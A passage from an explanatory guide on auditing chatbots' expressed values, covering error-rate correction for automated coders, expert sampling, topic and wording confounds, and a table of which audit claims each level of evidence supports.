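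That uncertainty can be large. If the reference sample contains only 20 replies that express tradition and the coder finds 16, its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 98 percent, which would put Chatbot A's corrected rate between 10 and 16 percent. Rates for rare values are even harder to correct. If a coder with an estimated specificity of 95 percent marks hedonism in 3 percent of replies, the formula gives a rate below zero. The auditors should then conclude that their specificity estimate is too imprecise or wrong for these replies, and ask experts to check more of these replies.

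Auditors who can show experts each chatbot's replies have a simpler option. From chatbot A's 1,000 replies, they could randomly choose 70 of the 140 that the coder marked for tradition and 215 of the 860 that it left unmarked. If the experts find tradition in 48 of the 70 and 6 of the 215, scaling up these counts gives an estimated 96 + 24 = 120 replies, or 12 percent. This method does not need error rates from other texts, but it does depend on checking unmarked replies, because checking only the marked ones would miss an estimated 24 cases.

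As with the simulated protests, neither correction can repair a mistaken definition in the codebook.

### Comparing models fairly

Even after correction, a difference between two chatbots may come from what their users ask about. Suppose both chatbots express tradition in 14 percent of family replies and 4 percent of work replies. If 80 percent of chatbot A's conversations and 20 percent of chatbot B's are about family, and the rest are about work, their overall rates will be 12 and 6 percent. Auditors should therefore compare the chatbots within each topic, or ask both the same questions.

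The wording of those questions matters too. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten questions from an international values survey. They varied the instructions, for example from neutral to friendly or combative, and repeated one version with different random seeds. In 49 of the 117 model-question pairs that they could measure, the model's own answers varied more across these changes than answers varied between models.

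A change of tone could also shift a model's position on a map of cultural values by as much as the distance between some countries. Free replies may be more or less stable than survey answers. Auditors can test this by asking each question in several versions, running each version more than once, and checking whether the difference between chatbots persists.

### What the auditors may claim

An audit report should state which model versions the auditors tested, when, and with what instructions. It should explain how they chose the conversations and say how many they excluded. It should also include the full codebook, identify who drafted it and who coded the replies, and give the agreement for each value and both the raw and the corrected rates. Readers can then see, for instance, that a developer's own model did the coding, or that experts checked only one of the two chatbots.

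None of this supports a claim about what a model values internally. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 106 models about 625 scenarios, found that advanced models' answers clustered tightly, and inferred an "intrinsic value system". But stable survey answers are evidence of a stable tendency in answering surveys. They are weak evidence about what a chatbot will recommend to a user, since the questionnaire in *STONIC* poorly predicted the values in free replies.

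Auditors need a written requirement to find that a model complies. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, and distinguishes between giving models clear rules and cultivating good values. Auditors can use it to decide what to look for, but wanting a model to be honest and caring does not set a limit on how many replies may fall short. Anthropic also acknowledges that the constitution does not specify how values should vary across languages.

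A testable requirement might be that no more than 1 percent of advice replies tell an adult to obey her parents without mentioning any alternative. If experts find no such reply in a random sample of 300, they can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. If they read only the replies that a model coder flags, and the coder finds half of the violations, they need a sample of about 600 replies for the same confidence.

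Each row of the table requires its own evidence and the evidence in the rows above it, except that a fixed codebook replaces the open-ended labels of the first row. Finding that one chatbot complies does not require the comparison in the fourth row.

| Evidence | Claim it permits | Claim it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| **Exploratory description:** a model names the values in a sample of replies, and people find its lists reasonable | "The model coder described some of these replies as promoting healthy boundaries." | How common any of Schwartz's values is |
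| **Reliable count:** coders apply a fixed, theory-based codebook and agree well enough on the value | "Coders using this codebook marked 14 percent of these replies as tradition." | That the code measures tradition as Schwartz defines it |
| **Valid estimate:** the code passes the validity tests, experts have approved every revision, and a random reference sample supplies the error rates | "About 12 percent of this chatbot's replies to such questions express tradition", with a margin of error | That another chatbot's rate is different |
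| **Comparison of models:** the chatbots face comparable questions, experts check replies from each, and the difference persists across wordings and coders from different model families | "Chatbot A expresses tradition more often than chatbot B in answer to these questions." | Why they differ, or which is better |
| **Finding of compliance:** auditors independent of the developer test a written requirement with a numerical limit, fixed before coding, on a sample of the uses it covers | "This version met the requirement during the period tested." | That later versions will comply, or that the model has good values |
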